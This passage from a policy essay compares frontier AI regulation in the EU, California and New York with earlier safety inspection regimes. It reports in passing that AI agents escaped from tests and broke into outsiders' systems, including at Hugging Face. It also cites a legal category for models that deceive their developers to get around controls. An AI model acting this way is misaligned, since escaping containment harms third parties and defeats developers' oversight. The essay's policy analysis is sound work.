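The history of product standards supports that view. Makers of baby walkers, for example, dealt with falls down stairs only after a federal agency began writing its own rule. The White House agreement has little comparable federal threat behind it, though state and European law provide some.

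### The EU's first enforcement test

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks they pose. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine developers.

The Commission sent its first requests for information about three weeks after gaining these powers, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether the models run in environments they can't break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office reportedly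 found the documents insufficient.

The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission wants to know more about how the companies' agents escaped from tests and whether the agents hit any EU-based organisations. In early December, a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

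The investigations may fail because the Act exempts research. Both companies' agents escaped during testing, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The exemption makes sense for most products, because a badly designed toaster can do little harm to the public while it is still in the laboratory. But an AI agent with internet access can attack a stranger's computer before its developer has sold anything, so an AI laboratory, like a chemical plant, can endanger the public simply by operating. Scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of models that companies develop in Europe for their own use.

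### California and New York

Both states' laws cover some of what happens inside the laboratory. Under SB 53, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must assess catastrophic risks from their own use of their models and send the state a summary, normally every three months. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The law also bars developers from making materially false statements about these risks.

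SB 53 does not provide for routine inspections. It partly makes up for this by protecting employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, and by requiring large developers to let staff raise concerns anonymously. Employees may notice problems that an inspector who visits occasionally would miss. But they have to recognise the danger, and they risk their careers even when the law protects them.

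New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bars large developers from developing or operating frontier models in the state unless they have registered and paid a share of the oversight office's costs (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). This requirement resembles a licence, but the registration form covers a company's owners, addresses and contact people, not the safety of its models. The office can also write further rules, including new reporting requirements (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026).

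In September 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire at New York's AI oversight office (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, the state's attorney general created a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

Federal officials may try to override both laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the White House told Spangler that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hurt American innovation. OpenAI wants Congress to build a national system out of the state laws and then pre-empt them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls this plan "reverse federalism". Its effect on safety would depend on whether the federal version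 is at least as strict as the state laws and has people to enforce it.

### How AI inspectors compare with earlier ones

| Regime | How often inspectors check | Powers or penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, from 1852 | Every boiler, every year | Pressure test, limits on working pressure |
| Underground coal mines, from 1969 | At least four times a year | Fines, and orders to leave dangerous areas |
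| OSHA, 2026 | Fewer than 1 in 100 workplaces a year | Up to about $165,000 per violation |
| EU AI Office, from August 2026 | No fixed schedule | Up to 3% of yearly sales, limits on selling a model |
| California's SB 53 | No routine inspections | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No routine inspections | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| CAISI | When developers agree | None |

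OSHA oversees too many workplaces to visit them all regularly, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. A few dozen skilled inspectors could visit each company as often as federal inspectors visit coal mines, or even work there permanently, as federal inspectors do at nuclear plants. It would be harder to hire inspectors who understand the models and to give those inspectors a right to see the logs, test results and unreleased systems.

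The state penalties are far higher than OSHA's but still small for these companies. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) sets the maximum fine at $3 million for each repeat violation. A company that considered only the fine would pay it rather than spend $30 million on a safeguard, even if it was certain to get caught. New York's penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

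The maximum European fine, 3 percent of yearly sales, could change that calculation. For a developer with $20 billion in sales, it would be $600 million, so even a 10 percent chance of the full fine would have an expected cost of $60 million, twice the price of the safeguard. But the Commission had not fined any developer under these rules by early December 2026, and the maximum would do little to deter developers who don't expect to pay it. The research exemption makes it hard to estimate the chance of a large fine over the summer's incidents.

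In both states, a company that makes a false safety statement or breaks a promise risks embarrassment in front of customers and investors as well as a fine. New York's law does not give victims a right to sue over a violation, so its direct enforcement depends on the attorney general.

### Reporting crashes

Inspectors can direct their effort better when they know what has gone wrong elsewhere. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. A crash can count if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't leave one out just because the system switched off at the last moment. NHTSA publishes much of the data.

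The reports are useful only if companies file them honestly and someone knows how far the vehicles have driven. Ten crashes in a million miles are much worse than ten in 50 million. Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine after omitting from its reports that its taxi had dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

Incidents involving AI agents are harder to count than car crashes. A crash usually leaves damage and witnesses, but a company hacked by an agent may not notice, and the developer's logs may be the only evidence. The 80 or so incidents in California's complaint against OpenAI are also hard to interpret without knowing how many tests the company ran.

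### Near misses and late discoveries

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In New York, *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026) sets the normal limit at 72 hours. But the deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. A developer that seldom checks its logs could leave a break-in unreported for months without missing a deadline.

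This happened in 2026, though not necessarily on purpose. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in September that it had found four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. It later found other incidents by searching old logs. A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped with incidents that nobody had noticed. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, but in August it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, which would close much of this gap.

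California's definition of a critical incident also leaves out most near misses. A loss of control or theft of model weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. One category requires no harm, but it applies only when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report it.

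Excluding near misses is a serious weakness in a law about catastrophes. Coal mine inspectors could learn from many nonfatal accidents. Near misses may be the only warning of an AI catastrophe, and regulators can't wait for several catastrophes to learn what causes them.

Both states keep incident reports out of public records, though New York will publish anonymous totals each year from 2028. Confidentiality can encourage people to report. Since 1976, pilots have sent confidential reports of mistakes and close calls to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally does not penalise them for unintentional violations they report in time. But publicity can improve safety too, as OSHA's press releases about violators did. A regulator could get some of both benefits by publishing the causes of each incident without naming the developer, so that other developers could fix the same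 weakness. However, there are so few developers that readers might easily guess which one was involved.

### Binding rules now or later?

People who want binding rules in the near future point out that damages cannot undo deaths, and that no company could pay for the worst disasters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a regulator modelled on the FAA, which could require tests and audits and block or reverse a model's release. Competition is another reason for rules, as it was for child-resistant lighters. A developer that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to one that doesn't, but a rule imposes the same delay on every developer.

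OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is more willing to tolerate some harm. In an October 2026 interview, he said that preventing every hack and scam would mean severely restricting access to AI, and that people would do far more good than harm with it. He would accept "bounded risks" but not catastrophic ones. This distinction is sensible if someone can tell these risks apart before a release, but current tests do this poorly.

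Critics of early regulation worry that it will lock in the wrong precautions. California kept its flawed flame test for furniture foam for almost forty years, and a required test for AI could become outdated much faster. The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mostly postponed the problem (Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). Arba Kokalari, the Swedish politician who led the European Parliament's work on those amendments, says the EU already has a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Axel Voss, from the same political group, complains that the Commission enforces the existing rules too weakly.

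Rules can also protect large companies from competition. The technology executive Darren Kimura told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI could afford the monitoring it asked California to require, while its competitors might not be able to. Large manufacturers may have supported early factory inspection laws to gain the same advantage. This is less of a concern with SB 53, because its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It would be a greater concern if every developer needed a licence.

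The worry that rules will lock in the wrong precautions applies more to some rules than to others. Requirements to keep logs, isolate dangerous tests, report near misses and admit outside inspectors should remain useful even if researchers change their minds about what makes a model dangerous. A law that names a particular test and passing score is much more likely to become outdated, so it makes sense to leave those details to a body that can revise them quickly.

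Whether officials should have the power to block a release is harder to settle. They could use it to stop a dangerous model, but without reliable tests they would also hold back some safe ones, and people would lose the benefits in the meantime. Under OpenAI's June proposal, CAISI would have no authority to stop a model's release even if it found the model dangerous, whereas a federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order the miners out at once.
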